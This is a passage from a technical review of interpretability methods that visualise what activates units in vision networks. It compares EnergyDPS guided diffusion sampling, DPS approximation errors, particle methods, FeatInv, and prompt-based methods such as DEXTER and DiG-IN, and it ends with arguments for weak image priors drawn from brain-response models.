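xₜ₋₁ = x′ₜ₋₁ + ζₜβg.

The first line is the ordinary sampling step, which mixes the current noisy image with the denoised estimate and adds noise z, scaled by σₜ. The second line adds the guidance, with step size ζₜ. Unlike EGG, EnergyDPS keeps the length of g, so the guidance weakens where the unit is less sensitive to changes in the image.

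β keeps its theoretical meaning only if the guidance step size, ζₜ, has the right value. An ordinary reverse step moves the image by (1 − αₜ)/√αₜ times the score function, so ζₜ must equal that factor for the guidance to act like βg added to the score function. Zhou and colleagues take ζₜ from DPS, set a "guidance learning rate" of 0.1, and tune each method until its images reach a comparable activation. They don't show that these settings give ζₜ the required value, so we don't know which β would, under the theory, produce the known activation of their published images.

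### The exact correction

Even with the right step size, g is only a substitute for the gradient that the tilt requires. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the exact one. Start from the tilted distribution and add noise to its images up to step t. The density of the result is

qₜ(xₜ) = (1/Z) ∫ p(x₀) exp(βs(x₀)) p(xₜ|x₀) dx₀ = (1/Z) · pₜ(xₜ) · E[exp(βs(x₀)) | xₜ].

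The last factor is an average over all the clean images that xₜ could have come from, weighted by how probable each one is. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

∇log qₜ(xₜ) = ∇log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇log E[exp(βs(x₀)) | xₜ].

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right. The second term is the exact correction, which nobody can compute directly for real images because a single noisy image is compatible with an enormous number of clean ones. DPS and EnergyDPS replace the average over those clean images with the value at one image, the denoised estimate x̂₀, so the correction becomes the gradient of βs(x̂₀).

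The substitution works well near the end of a run, when all compatible images are nearly identical. It is also exact at every noise level if the prior is a normal distribution and the unit's activation is a linear function of the pixels. Neither condition holds when a deep network is applied to photographs.

### A two-outcome example

Suppose an image is a single pixel, which is either black (−1) or white (+1) with equal probability. The unit's activation is zero for any value up to 0.5, then rises linearly to 4 at white. With β = 1, the tilt makes white e⁴, or about 55, times as common as black, so 98.2% of samples should be white.

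When the noisy image is xₜ = 0, black and white are equally probable, so x̂₀ is mid-grey and the unit's activation on it is zero. The table compares three possible sources of guidance at this point. The middle row shows what a network would learn if researchers trained it to predict the unit's activation from noisy images by minimising squared error, which Lu and colleagues list as another common method.

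| Quantity that guides the sampler | Its value at xₜ = 0 | Push towards white, in multiples of √ᾱₜ/(1 − ᾱₜ) |
|---|---|---|
| log of the average of exp(s), the exact form | 3.32 | 0.96 |
| average activation | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| activation of the average image, as in DPS | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the exact correction pushes strongly towards white. The average activation pushes about twice as hard as it should, and DPS doesn't push at all.

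A larger β can't fix this. DPS gives no guidance until x̂₀ passes 0.5, which happens when the probability of white reaches 75%. In an unguided run, this probability has no overall tendency to rise or fall, and it ends at either 0 or 100%. Let f be the fraction of unguided runs in which it ever reaches 75%. Three quarters of those runs end white, and all the others end black. Half of all unguided runs end white, so 0.75f = 0.5 and f is two thirds. Under DPS, the remaining third still end black because they never receive guidance. With small steps, at least about a third of the images DPS produces are therefore black, however large β is, while the correct share at β = 1 is 1.8%.

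The threshold is plausible because an SAE feature's activation, measured after the Top-k step, is flat at zero over much of image space. A real image can reach an active region in many more ways than a single pixel can, and EnergyDPS did reach high activations on the features that Zhou and colleagues tested. But the example shows that guidance can miss kinds of image that activate the unit strongly if their blurred early versions don't activate it.

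DPS can also steer sampling when it shouldn't. If the unit responded only to mid-grey, the tilt would leave black and white equally common, since neither activates it. DPS would still pull xₜ towards the undecided state, because the average image is grey. With real pictures, this would favour something between two plausible images. *Local MAP Sampling for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its method is less likely than DPS to generate samples in such regions.

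The gap tends to widen as β grows. When the activation varies only a little among the compatible images, the exact quantity is approximately βE[s] + ½β²Var(s), where the mean and variance are over those images. The single estimate does not account for the variance term, which grows with the square of β. In two-dimensional tests, Lu and colleagues found that their method did better than the approximate ones, especially at large β.

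### What the sampler draws from

Zhou and colleagues say in their main text that they prove EnergyDPS is "a faithful sampler" of the tilted distribution under mild conditions. However, the theorem in their appendix is about a different sampler, which uses the exact correction. In the appendix, they call this correction generally intractable and describe EnergyDPS as a "plug-in" approximation that trades exactness for generality. The appendix's description is correct, because the proof shows that an ideal version of the method would work but doesn't bound the error of the version that produced the images.

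Zhou and colleagues' toy comparison of three samplers doesn't measure this error either. It left out the exact tilt, although they had computed it for the same four clusters in another experiment. Comparing the samplers against it would have shown how large the approximation error is.

Studies of DPS for its original purpose, reconstructing images from measurements, have found substantial errors on small problems with known answers. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) tested priors with only a few possible values. With one lopsided prior, DPS missed the correct answer completely. With another, increasing the step size ζ made DPS produce one value less and less often, though it should have been among the most common. In some examples DPS still reached the correct distribution, even when its intermediate estimates were wrong, so a good final result on one problem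 is weak evidence that DPS will be accurate on another.

Researchers also disagree about whether DPS samples at all. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) argues that DPS comes closer to finding the most probable image given the measurement than to sampling. This would explain why DPS produces little variety, and why it still works when combined with Adam, an optimisation algorithm. *Local MAP Sampling* instead treats DPS as a method that aims to sample the whole posterior, and finds that it coincides with a step-by-step search for the most probable image only in Gaussian settings.

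This matters a lot for Zhou and colleagues because their main objection to activation maximisation is that it returns the peak of a distribution instead of typical samples. If EnergyDPS also seeks peaks, it has part of the same fault.

*Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (2026) suggests an explanation that fits the evidence better than either label. It derives a formula for the distribution that DPS produces when the measurement is a linear function of the image. According to this formula, DPS overstates the precision of the measurement by an amount that varies between images. In one two-dimensional example, the resulting tilt is always stronger than the intended value of 1. An excessive tilt reduces the variety of the samples without collapsing them onto a single peak. The formula may not carry over to the activation of a deep network, but it gives a reason to check the variety of the generated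 images.

The available measurements on DINOv3 can't settle the question. For feature 81, Zhou and colleagues compared 2,000 guided images with 2,000 unguided ones using the kernel inception distance (KID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's feature space. The KID was 29.7 at a mean activation of 6.17 and 64.66 at a mean of 16.17, compared with 0.32 between two unguided sets. The researchers consider the increase consistent with sampling from a feature-induced posterior, but the distance would also increase if the sampler kept producing a handful of similar images.

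A better test would use a feature that ordinary images activate fairly often, because the waste described at the start of this section would then be tolerable. Researchers could generate a large unguided set, weight each image by exp(βs), and compare the kinds of image in the weighted set with those in a guided set that has the same mean activation.

### Learned predictors and particle methods

Lu and colleagues remove the approximation by training a network to predict log E[exp(βs(x₀)) | xₜ] from the noisy image. Their method, contrastive energy prediction, takes a batch of K clean images, computes a weight exp(βs) for each, and adds noise to them all. The network learns to predict from the noisy versions how the total weight divides among them. With unlimited data and capacity, the gradient of the trained network equals the exact correction. In practice, they normalise the weights within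 each batch to keep training stable, which introduces a bias that shrinks as K grows. When they used the same idea to steer towards ImageNet classes, it did about as well as classifier guidance, scoring 4.74 against 4.59 on FID, a measure of distance from real images where lower is better.

This method requires training a new network for every energy. Lu and colleagues trained three to tint images red, green and blue. Zhou and colleagues want to examine thousands of features at several guidance strengths, so they reject the method. Training would also be harder for rare features. Every photograph has some colour, but if only one image in 10,000 activates a feature, a batch of 64 contains such an image only about 0.6% of the time, and the other batches provide almost no information about the feature.

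Particle methods need no training. They run many guided samples in parallel and give each a weight that corrects for errors in the guidance so far. Periodically, they copy the samples with high weights and drop those with low ones. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) lists the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, MCGDiff and Filtering for Posterior Sampling among these methods, and calls the approach theoretically well founded. In the two-outcome example, the weights would cut the share of black images from at least a third to about 1.8%, given enough samples. Weights can also be applied after sampling, and *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* derives the ones that turn a set of finished DPS samples into an exact representation of the target.

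Using many particles takes more computing time. At 96 seconds per image, 100 particles for one feature would take about two hours and 40 minutes, compared with just over six minutes for a gallery of four images. If the guidance is poor, a few particles may end up with nearly all the weight, and the final set will contain many near-copies. Weighting also can't recover a kind of image that no particle reached.

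It takes less compute to keep the single estimate and add information about how widely the compatible images vary. Tweedie Moment Projected Diffusions, another method on that list, estimates their covariance. This still summarises a complicated set of images with a mean and a spread, so it wouldn't solve the threshold problem in general.

EnergyDPS is a reasonable compromise for surveying thousands of features. The particle methods are worth the extra computation when making a claim about what share of a feature's images are of a given kind, because the approximation can distort that share.

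### Settings that shape the images

A transcoder feature has an activation at each position of a 16 × 16 grid, and the sampler needs one number. Zhou and colleagues use

s(x) = 0.3 × (the largest activation) + 0.7 × (the average activation, counting negative values as zero).

The weight on the maximum, α = 0.3, has a large effect on which images score well. A feature that reaches 20 at one position and zero elsewhere gives a score of about 6, while one that reaches 20 everywhere gives a score of 20. An image can score 16 with an activation of 16 at every position, but it needs about 53 if only one position is active. The formula therefore favours images in which the pattern is large or appears many times. Someone who sees a gallery of such images could wrongly conclude that the feature itself responds most strongly to large or repeated patterns.

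Zhou and colleagues say that the mixture is more stable than the maximum alone and helps suppress repetitive textures. The effect on textures is surprising, since the average rewards repetition, and they don't give measurements for it. Guidance from one position at a time may be so erratic that it creates textures of its own. Generating the same features with several values of α would show how much the results depend on it.

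The cap that switches off the guidance has a more precise effect. A cap at activation c is the same as replacing s(x) with the smaller of s(x) and c, because that function has a gradient of zero above c. The sampler is therefore aiming at

p(x) exp(β · min(s(x), c)).

All images above the cap now get the same boost, so their relative frequencies stay the same as among ordinary images. In the three-image example, a cap of 2 with β = 2 gives 14% inactive images, 77% moderate ones and 9% strong ones. The moderate and strong kinds keep their ordinary ratio of nine to one, as they did under the hard cut-off. As β increases, the inactive share shrinks towards zero, so with strong guidance and a cap, EnergyDPS approximates the hard cut-off that Zhou and colleagues argue against. This may be an improvement for a viewer who wants to know what usually activates the unit.

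The number of steps matters because each step relies on a single gradient. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues shortened a 1,000-step process to 100 steps for one neuron model and 50 for the other. With fewer steps, the sampler moves further based on each denoised estimate, including the blurry early ones. Zhou and colleagues keep the original DPS schedule.

EGG images also depend on two choices outside the diffusion process. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues fix the norm (overall magnitude) of the image that the neuron model receives, which limits its contrast. They also generate three images from different random starts and keep the one with the highest activation. Selecting an image this way makes sense when the goal is to excite a neuron, but the result is no longer a typical sample.

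### Matching a whole feature vector

The energy doesn't have to come from one unit. Let f(x) be all the activations of a layer, written as one long vector, and let f* be the vector for a particular photograph. Taking the squared distance ‖f(x) − f*‖² as the energy gives the distribution

p(x) exp(−β‖f(x) − f*‖²),

which favours natural images that the layer represents in nearly the same way as the photograph. The variation among them shows which details the layer has discarded. If the samples agree on the animal and its pose but differ in the colour of the background, the layer probably doesn't record that colour precisely.

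The algorithm stays the same, except that g is now the gradient of the negative distance. This is the kind of problem DPS was originally designed for, with the vision network as the measuring instrument and f* as the measurement. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used EGG in a similar way to reconstruct images from the predicted responses of neurons. The method also has the same errors as DPS. If the sampler treats the measurement as more precise than it is, the images will vary too little, and the layer will seem to preserve more detail than it does.

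Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, train a model for this task instead of guiding one. They freeze the weights of a text-to-image diffusion model and add a trainable branch, called a ControlNet, that takes the feature map as input. The text prompt is always the same generic phrase. The branch learns from ImageNet photographs and their feature maps to help the frozen model predict noise. After training, generating an image requires no gradient from the vision network.

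FeatInv has a separate version for each of three classifiers, and each version took 45 to 60 hours to train on two L40 GPUs. In that much GPU time, EnergyDPS could generate roughly 3,400 to 4,500 images on its faster hardware. After training, FeatInv needs only about four seconds per image, so it takes less GPU time overall to invert many feature maps from the same layer. Another layer or network requires new training.

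The trained model reproduces the feature map only approximately. The researchers passed each generated image back through the classifier and compared the new feature map with the original using cosine similarity, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The median similarity was 0.61 for ConvNeXt, 0.57 for SwinV2 and 0.40 for ResNet50. The classifier's top prediction for the original photograph was among its top five for the generated image in 94% of cases for ConvNeXt, 95% for SwinV2 and 87% for ResNet50. When the researchers first averaged the feature map over all positions, the similarity fell below 0.2 and the top-five figure fell to between 42% and 47%, so the layout of the map carries much of the information.

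FeatInv's images transfer well between networks. For 95% of the images generated from ConvNeXt's features, SwinV2's top five predictions included the original top prediction, about the same rate as for ConvNeXt itself. This suggests that the images don't rely on quirks of one network, since an image that did would be unlikely to work on another. Guided sampling can more easily exploit such quirks because it follows the network's own gradient at every step. But it also measures the activation as it goes and can keep adjusting the image until it reaches the target, whereas FeatInv has no comparable way to correct an image that misses its feature map.

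## The case for steering through prompts and latent codes

EnergyDPS adjusts the image at every denoising step. Competing methods leave the sampler unchanged and search for an input that makes it generate images the unit responds to. These methods use text-to-image diffusion models, usually Stable Diffusion, which start from a written prompt and random noise. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, which the denoising network uses at every step. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The noise is a latent, an array smaller than the image, which the model denoises and then decodes into pixels.

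Both inputs are lists of numbers, so a researcher can improve them by gradient ascent on the unit's activation. The methods differ mainly in how much they constrain this search.

### Soft prompts, real words and latents

*Diffexplainer* (2024) introduced the use of soft prompts for this purpose. A soft prompt is a vector that takes the place of a word but can have any value, so it needn't correspond to a word in any language. Zhou and colleagues write the objective as

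c* = argmax E[s(x)], over prompts c, with x drawn from p(x|c),

where p(x|c) is the distribution of images that the model generates from c. In their version, the prompt is "photo of" followed by five soft vectors. The result is a prompt rather than a picture, so it can produce any number of different images.

People cannot read a soft prompt, however, so *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a prompt made of real words. It starts from a template such as "a picture of a … with … and …" and completes it using BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks. Without guidance, BERT would pick words that are common in such a sentence, so DEXTER puts one adjustable vector of 768 numbers in front of the template to influence its choices. The search changes only this vector. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence, and the network under study processes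 the image. The loss is −n for an internal neuron with activation n, and −log n for an output class with probability n.

Choosing a word is all or nothing, which would normally block the gradient. DEXTER avoids this with the Gumbel-softmax, a randomised choice with a usable gradient. But the gradient must still pass back through the vision network, the diffusion model and BERT, and Carnemolla and colleagues found that it was often too weak by the time it arrived. For each blank, they therefore keep a record of the word with the best average loss so far, and add a penalty when BERT gives that word a low probability. When DEXTER filled several blanks, the classifier assigned 75% of the resulting images to the target class with this record and only 12% without it.

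After finding a prompt that works, DEXTER collects 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class. GPT-4o mini captions each image, and a second instance turns the captions into a report on what the class seems to depend on and whether it looks biased.

DiG-IN, the method of Augustin and colleagues, doesn't try to end in words. It uses a sampler that adds no noise after the start, so the finished image is a fixed function of the inputs. To visualise neuron n, it solves

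max φₙ(D(z₀(z_T, C₁…C_T, ∅₁…∅_T))).

Here z_T is the starting latent, and C_t holds the prompt vectors at step t. At each step, the sampler also makes a prediction for an empty prompt, with vectors ∅_t, to strengthen the effect of the real prompt. D decodes the denoised latent z₀ into an image, and φₙ is the neuron's activation. The search can change all the inputs, including giving the model a different prompt at every step, which isn't possible with a single written sentence.

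Because the search has so much freedom, it needs a good starting point. A vision-language model lists the objects in the training images that most activate the neuron, Stable Diffusion generates images of each object, and the search starts from the object whose images produce the highest average activation. DiG-IN's neuron visualisations therefore depend on training images, while DEXTER needs only the trained network.

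### What a prompt can reveal

The best argument for expressing the explanation in words comes from DEXTER's results on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Carnemolla and colleagues ran the search four times for each class, excluding words already found. It returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. None of these words refers to a bird. A viewer shown images of ducks on lakes couldn't tell whether the classifier relied on the duck or the lake, but these words make it fairly obvious that it relied on the background.

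The researchers also used the words to sort the training images by whether the background matched the class, then trained a new classifier that gave more weight to the groups it did badly on. Accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 92.4% for the best rival method. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which few blond people are men, worst-group accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary training. Finding the words required no data, though sorting and retraining did.

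Prompts are also quick to reuse. The search takes about ten minutes per class on three H100 GPUs, after which generating 100 images and a report takes about 15 seconds. EnergyDPS would take hours because it repeats the guidance for each image.

The other attraction is realism, since every image comes from an unmodified model trained on ordinary pictures. But some inputs can still make that model produce unrealistic images. Carnemolla and colleagues, whose group largely overlaps with DiffExplainer's, say that DiffExplainer's images of internal features often turn into abstract patterns. DEXTER scored 0.94 on CLIP-IQA, which uses CLIP to judge whether an image is closer to "Good photo" or "Bad photo", and DiffExplainer scored 0.89. Restricting the search to real words, as DEXTER does, seems to help keep the images realistic as well as making the prompt readable.

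### DEXTER's own evaluation

Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER's prompts with simpler ones on 30 ImageNet classes. For 15 of them, an earlier project had marked all five of the classifier's leading features as spurious, meaning they reflect something incidental, such as the background. For the other 15, it had marked all five as core features of the object. Stable Diffusion generated 100 images per class from each kind of prompt, and the table shows how many of these, on average, the classifier assigned to the right class.

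| Source of the prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

On the core classes, DEXTER beats the bare class name by only 1.5 images in 100. A prompt that just names a tiger is enough to produce an image that the classifier labels as a tiger. Almost all of the gain is on the spurious classes, which makes sense if DEXTER is adding background cues that the name leaves out. The results vary a lot between classes, with some at 100 and others at 20. The DiffExplainer row is weak evidence about DiffExplainer's own images, because the comparison replaced its soft prompts with captions. The table counts the classifier's decisions, so it doesn't show how strongly any internal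 unit responded.

The evidence on internal features comes from a study with 100 crowd workers. They saw a generated image next to a real photograph, with a heatmap marking the region that activated a feature in the classifier's penultimate layer, and chose the kind of similarity they saw. Workers more often chose meaning or context for DEXTER's images and shape, colour or texture for DiffExplainer's, and they chose "none" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032). The researchers don't report how strongly the images activated the features.

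The written reports are harder to assess. To test them, Carnemolla and colleagues trained age classifiers on face photographs, some with a deliberate gender imbalance, and asked the same workers how well each report identified the presence or absence of gender bias. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5, but the question told workers whether the classifier had the bias, so they were checking each report against a known answer. The report on 20-to-29-year-olds, where men were overrepresented, mentions a slight focus on male subjects, but only after claims about skin tone and idealised facial features. The researchers hadn't introduced those biases, and the evaluation doesn't show whether they were real. Someone who didn't know about the gender imbalance would have had three candidate biases and no way to choose between them.

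A further experiment tested whether the reports contain invented cues. For each of the 30 classes, the researchers took the most prominent visual cue from the report, added it to the class name, and generated another 100 images. On average, the classifier assigned 81.1 of the 100 images to the right class, up from 64.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 25 for the increase. Twenty classes improved, seven were already at 100, and three got worse. The largest drop was for "rifle", which lost 17 images when the researchers added "individuals in dark clothing". Carnemolla and colleagues count this as a clear failure.

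They conclude that the cues are faithful to the classifier, but some of the largest gains have another possible explanation. "Space bar" rose from 6 to 57 and "puck" from 0 to 79, and those starting scores are so low that Stable Diffusion may simply have drawn the wrong thing. Augustin and colleagues found that a classifier built on CLIP assigns the label "space bar" to a picture of those words against outer space, and Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder. If Stable Diffusion made a similar mistake, a cue about keyboards would help it draw the right object and raise the score, whatever the classifier relied on. Comparing real photographs of space bars with and without the cue would distinguish between the two explanations.

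### Neuron counterfactuals

DiG-IN can also start from a real photograph and change it so that one neuron's activation rises or falls. Augustin and colleagues call the results neuron counterfactuals. They first find a latent and a set of empty-prompt vectors that make Stable Diffusion reproduce the photograph. A segmentation model then marks the main object, and the search maximises

±φₙ(x) − w₁‖S(z − z′)‖² − w₂‖S(x − x′)‖²,

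where x and z are the new image and its latent, x′ and z′ are the originals, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The mask S is about 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere (the method uses one version for pixels and another for latents). The plus sign raises the neuron's activation and the minus sign lowers it. The penalties keep the object nearly the same and leave the background free to change.

Augustin and colleagues applied this to neurons that earlier researchers had labelled spurious in ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier. For a neuron linked to the class "prairie chicken", raising the activation added dry grass around the bird, and lowering it removed the grass. The classifier's confidence in "prairie chicken" changed greatly even though the bird barely changed. For "fiddler crab", the cue was sand. An older attack on the same neurons achieved higher activations, but its images explained less because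 they contained mostly artificial patterns and tended to reduce confidence in the class.

A pair of edited photographs is easier to interpret than a gallery because most of the image stays fixed. It's good evidence that the classifier uses dry grass to recognise prairie chickens, but weaker evidence about what the neuron does, because the edit affects many neurons at once and any of them could be responsible for the change in confidence. The penalty also limits what the search can find. If a neuron responded to both the bird and the grass, the search would still show mainly grass, because the penalty for changing the bird is too large. Repeating the search with the background fixed and the bird free to change would show whether the neuron responds to the bird too.

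Another of their experiments shows that a background cue alone can change a classifier's prediction. Augustin and colleagues started from photographs of a fireboat and an alligator and maximised a direction in the classifier's feature space that earlier work had linked to "great white shark". The water's surface changed, and the classifier predicted "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

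They also made images for four neurons in another classifier that all respond to some kind of water, and tested each neuron on the images made for the other three. Each neuron responded strongly only to its own images. This check is useful for any visualisation method, because we would learn little about any one neuron from images that activated all four equally.

The researchers confirmed DiG-IN's most convincing results on real photographs. They searched for images that a CLIP classifier and an ordinary ImageNet classifier disagree about, and found that CLIP labels waffles as "waffle iron" and stone arch bridges as "steel arch bridge". Real images from a large web collection produced the same errors, and CLIP also labeled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set as "steel arch bridge". The researchers needed the diffusion model to come up with the hypothesis, but the evidence for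 it doesn't depend on generated images. They also tested their class counterfactuals, which edit a photograph to change the predicted class, on people. Participants preferred them to an earlier method's in 59.5% of comparisons and preferred the earlier method's in 18.1%. The researchers haven't run a comparable test of the neuron counterfactuals.

### The prompt bottleneck

Zhou and colleagues object that prompts can reach only some of the possible distributions of images. Let Q be the set of distributions that a text-to-image model can produce from a prompt, p the model's distribution without one, and q_β the tilted distribution with mean activation m. They prove that

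min KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + inf KL(q‖q_β),

where the minimum on the left and the infimum (the lowest value that can be reached or approached) on the right are both over distributions q in Q with a mean activation of at least m. In words, even the best prompt that activates the unit strongly enough takes the images further from ordinary ones than the tilt does. The extra distance is at least the gap between the tilt and the nearest distribution that such a prompt can produce.

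In the three-image example, suppose the only prompt that reaches the target gives the same mix of images as the cut-off. The prompt's KL is then about 1.1 nats higher than the tilt's, and this difference equals the KL from the prompt's distribution to the tilt. As with the cut-off, the higher KL doesn't necessarily make its images harder to interpret.

The inequality follows from the identity used to prove the tilt optimal. The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to language, so the inequality holds for any restricted set of distributions. If some prompt produced the tilt exactly, the extra term would be zero. The dispute is about how large the term is for real units, which the theorem doesn't determine. The inequality also applies to the images EnergyDPS produces, since its approximate guidance doesn't sample exactly from the tilt either.

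Zhou and colleagues expect the gap to be large for features that are finely detailed, hard to put into words, or responsive to several unrelated things. For example, a prompt for human faces would miss the windows that also activated AlexNet's face neuron. Repeating the search while excluding earlier words, as Carnemolla and colleagues did for Waterbirds, could recover some of what a single prompt misses, but it wouldn't show how common each kind of image should be.

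This objection largely doesn't apply to DiG-IN, because it can change the starting latent as well as the prompt vectors. However, DiG-IN returns individual optimised images, and the best image may be unlike a typical one. Its formula for visualising neurons doesn't keep the latent close to typical noise.

### The test on feature 9863

To see whether the bottleneck matters in practice, Zhou and colleagues ran DEXTER on feature 9863 of their DINOv3 transcoder, whose top images seem to show wing-like shapes. DEXTER's best result reached an activation of 1.4, compared with 15.8 for EnergyDPS and 14.7 for MACO, which optimises an image directly. They attribute DEXTER's failure to the limits of discrete words.

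This example covers only one feature, and the people who ran the test were proposing a rival method. They report that DEXTER was often unstable on features, but they give a figure only for this one and don't describe the settings they used. DEXTER's own results show how much the settings matter, since removing the record of good words cut its success rate from 75% to 12%.

The activation could also be low because DEXTER's search missed suitable words. A class probability is never exactly zero, and −log n rises steeply as the probability falls, so the search can improve even a poor prompt. A sparse feature may be at or near zero for almost every prompt, which gives the search very little information about which prompts are better. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could caption the real photographs that activate feature 9863 most, give the captions to Stable Diffusion, and measure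 the activation. If "a bird with outstretched wings" reached 15, the words would be adequate and the search would have failed to find them.

DiffExplainer's result also complicates the argument, because it shows that a search through prompts can activate internal features strongly when it doesn't have to use real words. Its soft prompts reached an activation of 16.5 on the same feature, the highest of the four methods. Over 100 random features, DiffExplainer averaged 15.3 and EnergyDPS averaged 16.2, though Zhou and colleagues tuned the methods to reach similar levels.

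Zhou and colleagues' remaining complaint about DiffExplainer is that its images often suggest a different subject from the real images that activate the feature. Raters also found them less clear than those from EnergyDPS. The bottleneck could explain both results, but the two methods also used different image models. DiffExplainer ran on Stable Diffusion, while EnergyDPS used a model trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the transcoder's training images and the real images used for comparison. Isolating the effect of prompts would require running EnergyDPS on Stable Diffusion too.

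### Adding a CLIP score to the guidance

Zhou and colleagues also argue that an explanation goes astray when something other than the unit helps to steer it. They added a second term to EnergyDPS, so that it aimed at

p(x) exp(βs(x) + ηf(x)),

where f(x) is a CLIP score for how well the image matches a fixed prompt, and η sets its weight. The prompt described a great white shark swimming in clear blue water. They then compared four images on which the feature's activation was nearly the same.

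| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's activation | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 16.1 |
| CLIP score | 4.2 | 10.1 | 31.3 | 40.8 |

The content of the images changed markedly as the CLIP score rose, even though the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. When the added term instead rewarded similarity to a particular photograph, the images resembled that photograph, again at a similar activation.

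Zhou and colleagues take this as a warning about methods that add a task, such as matching a text or a label, to the study of an internal unit. The warning is fair but doesn't apply directly to DiffExplainer or DEXTER. When the target is an internal neuron, both methods change the prompt only to raise the neuron's activation, not to match a fixed text.

The experiment also raises a problem for EnergyDPS. If very different images can activate a feature to about 16, the activation doesn't determine much of what is in the picture, and something else has to fill in the rest. In this experiment it was a sentence about sharks. Ordinarily it is the image model's prior, which favors common images. The experiment used only four images and one prompt, but the problem probably isn't limited to text.

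### Output classes and internal features

Zhou and colleagues accept that the bottleneck is much less serious for a classifier's output classes, because a label usually corresponds to a prompt. In one of DEXTER's runs for the class "patio", the best word so far changed from "head" to "tree", "house", "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio". *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) relies on the same correspondence. It uses a vision-language model to build a hierarchy of describable attributes, then a text-to-image model to explain classifiers for subjects such as faces, architecture and retinal health.

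But a class can also depend on things that a list of nouns wouldn't capture. When Augustin and colleagues searched for images that an adversarially robust classifier recognises and a standard one doesn't, the objects kept their shapes but lost most of their texture, leaving smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. They found this with DiG-IN, which adjusts latents and prompt vectors. DEXTER, which fills a template with words for objects, might well have missed it.

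Some internal units, however, are easy to describe. Sand, dry grass and the four kinds of water all came from neurons in a classifier's last layer before the output, which should be closest to the labels. Feature 9863 comes from an intermediate layer of DINOv3, which learned without labels. So the objection probably depends more on whether a caption would mention what activates a unit than on whether the unit is internal.

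If units become easier to describe in deeper layers, prompt-based methods should do better there. In the only available comparison, scores fell slightly instead. Zhou and colleagues ran DiffExplainer on features from layers 5, 20 and 25 of the same stage of DINOv3, and its score on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, went from 0.35 to 0.33 to 0.32. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because a sharp picture of the wrong thing can score well and DiffExplainer isn't limited to real words. The captioning test suggested for feature 9863 would be more informative if repeated on many features at each depth and on the output classes.

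## The case for keeping the image prior weak

Some researchers conclude that the prior should be as weak as possible, because a unit's activation can leave much of the picture for the image model to fill in. Whatever the prior adds didn't come from the network under study and may hide what activates the unit most strongly.

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimising an image is useful because it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies those causes. If a bird detector's activation doesn't depend on branches, its gradient at the branch pixels is close to zero. Optimising only for that activation therefore won't add a branch, but a natural-image prior may well add one.

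Someone who has only one gallery of images made with a learned prior cannot separate the prior's contribution from the vision model's. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, say that a learned prior makes this separation impossible. That is too strong, since a researcher could swap the image model for another and see what changes.

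### Dogs in the face region

*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* applies this reasoning to the human brain. The researchers trained networks to predict brain-scan responses to photographs, then optimised images to raise the predicted response of single voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures. The images contained large and small circles arranged roughly like a face for a region that responds to faces, and letter-like strokes for a region that responds to written words.

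The researchers avoided an image generator here because it may favour complete objects, especially those common in its training data. They cite an earlier study that used a generator and found many dogs among the preferred images for the face region. ImageNet includes 120 dog breeds but has no category for people.

The tilted distribution shows how a prior could cause this. Suppose a human face gives a unit an activation of 5 and a dog's face gives it 4, but the image model produces dogs' faces 50 times as often. At β = 1, the tilt raises the ratio of human faces to dogs' faces by a factor of only e, about 2.7, so dogs' faces still outnumber human faces by about 18 to one. Human faces become more common only when β exceeds log 50, about 3.9. Below that, a viewer could easily mistake the unit for a dog detector.

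The real case is less clear because, as the researchers point out, most models of brain responses build on networks trained on ImageNet, so the dogs may have come from the model under study rather than the generator. They also tried generators on their own model, which learned from brain data alone. The images became easier to understand and still showed the expected categories. The researchers conclude that images made with and without a generator are both useful.

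Another of their experiments makes a better case for a weak prior. They retrained the face model without any photographs of people. It still had 1,935 voxels that responded selectively to heads, compared with 2,192 before, but the optimised images now showed concentric circles. Earlier brain studies had found that the face region responds strongly to concentric patterns. An image model trained on photographs would rarely produce bare rings, so it would probably have turned them into a face or a wheel. The viewer then wouldn't have learned that rings alone are enough to activate these voxels.

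*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports similar fragments from another model of brain responses. Its optimised images show facial features for the face region, and straight lines rather than whole scenes for a region that responds to places.

### Transformations and frequency penalties

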